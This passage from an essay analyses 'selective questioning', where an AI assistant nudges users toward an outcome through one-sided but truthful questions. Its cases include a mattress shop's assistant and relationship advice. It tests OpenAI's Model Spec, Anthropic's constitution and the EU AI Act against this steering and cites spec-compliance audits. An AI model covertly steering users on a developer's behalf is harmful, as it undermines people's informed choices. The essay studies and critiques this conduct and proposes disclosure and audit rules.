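That suggests telling people "You are talking to an AI" may do little to protect them. It is weaker evidence about step 4, because a label about who wrote a message is different from a warning such as "I'll be asking mostly about your reasons to stop." To test the warning, researchers could randomly give it to half the users of a steering chatbot, then compare what the two groups said and did.

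The designer should give the warning whatever such a trial found, because Lena can't ask for balanced questions unless she knows that the ones she is getting aren't balanced.

### Would the current rules catch it?

Most rules about manipulation make it easy to judge obvious cases such as lies, threats and false urgency. Selective questioning tests these rules better, because the shop's assistant can sell more mattresses while asking only fair questions and repeating only what the customer really said.

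OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Its section "Don't have an agenda" counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering, but forbids steering only when the model pursues "an agenda of its own". The rule therefore doesn't cover a model that steers customers to serve the mattress shop's agenda.

These rules give developers, in this case the shop, a good deal of freedom, and developers' instructions take precedence over the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the user asks what the model believes, and OpenAI approves of the model arguing against it. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. The model is not supposed to quietly follow instructions in a way that would mislead the user, but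 OpenAI makes an exception for instructions the developer has explicitly marked as confidential. A shop could use that exception to hide what step 4 is meant to reveal.

OpenAI sets an outer limit by committing not to allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment doesn't define manipulation, so it is unclear whether a series of well-chosen questions about sleep would count. OpenAI holds its own products to a higher standard. In ChatGPT, the model must not let outside customisation introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI only encourages other companies to follow its principles on transparency, so Ellen would have more protection in ChatGPT than in another company's app built on the same model.

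OpenAI reasonably argues for giving developers this latitude because the company would be ruling on morality for everyone if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society. It also trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. Competition may limit restrictions, which users notice, but it is much less likely to limit a slant in the questions, because users won't leave over a slant they don't notice.

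One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily a one-sided question can pass as neutral. A user is no longer sure she likes her boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI rejects a reply that tells her yes. The reply it approves says that only she can decide and asks her to think back to when things started to change and "what felt different". This is kind, and OpenAI presents it as support for her autonomy, but she will probably answer with what has gone wrong. An MI counsellor who wanted her to leave could ask the same question. Also asking what she still values in him would have balanced the reply.

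OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added guidance on how a model should use memories and past conversations to work out what someone wants, which is relevant to Martin's gym membership.

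Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two versions and finds them similar in practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same and the outer limits have not changed, so the gap for developers probably remains. Selective questioning is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in such cases.

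In a passage of the new version that an MI counsellor would recognise, OpenAI wants the model to consider that a choice which seems harder now may better serve a user's "deeper commitments", and to help the user reflect on that. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. This describes good help for Lena with smoking. For Ellen, the help would depend on whether the model takes her deeper commitment to be to her marriage or to her independence. The model could guide her reflection towards whichever it picks without deciding for her.

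Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its model Claude, which it published in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (Mowshowitz) quotes its honesty standards, which include being "non-manipulative". Anthropic argues that honesty is more important for Claude than for a person because of Claude's influence on society.

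Anthropic expects Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It treats selective emphasis as deceptive when it creates a false impression. It also asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Companies that build on Claude may not use it against their users' interests.

Anthropic's most useful guidance for this purpose is that Claude should suspect manipulation if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out. Lena's chatbot passes this test because it has already told her. The mattress shop's assistant probably fails, although it has said nothing false. Anthropic's rules are therefore the most likely of the three to catch selective questioning, but they depend on the model noticing what it is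 doing, and a model biased by its training may not.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three with legal force. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a false statement, so it could in principle cover selective questioning.

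In practice, the requirement of significant harm excludes most goal-directed questions. Buying an unnecessary mattress is not significant harm, and the Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Omar's lunchtime walks would not qualify either. Ellen's case might qualify if an assistant kept leading her towards staying with someone dangerous, but a lawyer would have to show that the questions had changed her decision.

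The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 take into account that a system may learn to manipulate during training without anyone intending it, which is the danger of rewarding change talk. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by how open the influence is, which gives a company a legal reason to carry out step 4.

A good rule helps only if the model follows it. When OpenAI tested its models against its own Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new version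 of the Spec.

Such audits show that outsiders can test a written rule if it is specific enough. Testing one reply at a time would miss selective questioning, because each question can be fair even when the set is not. Developers could add a rule that covers whole conversations. Under this rule, a system instructed to favour an outcome must tell the user so before it asks for reasons, and a system without such instructions must give each option similar attention. An auditor could check the first requirement by looking for the disclosure and the second by counting the questions about each option.
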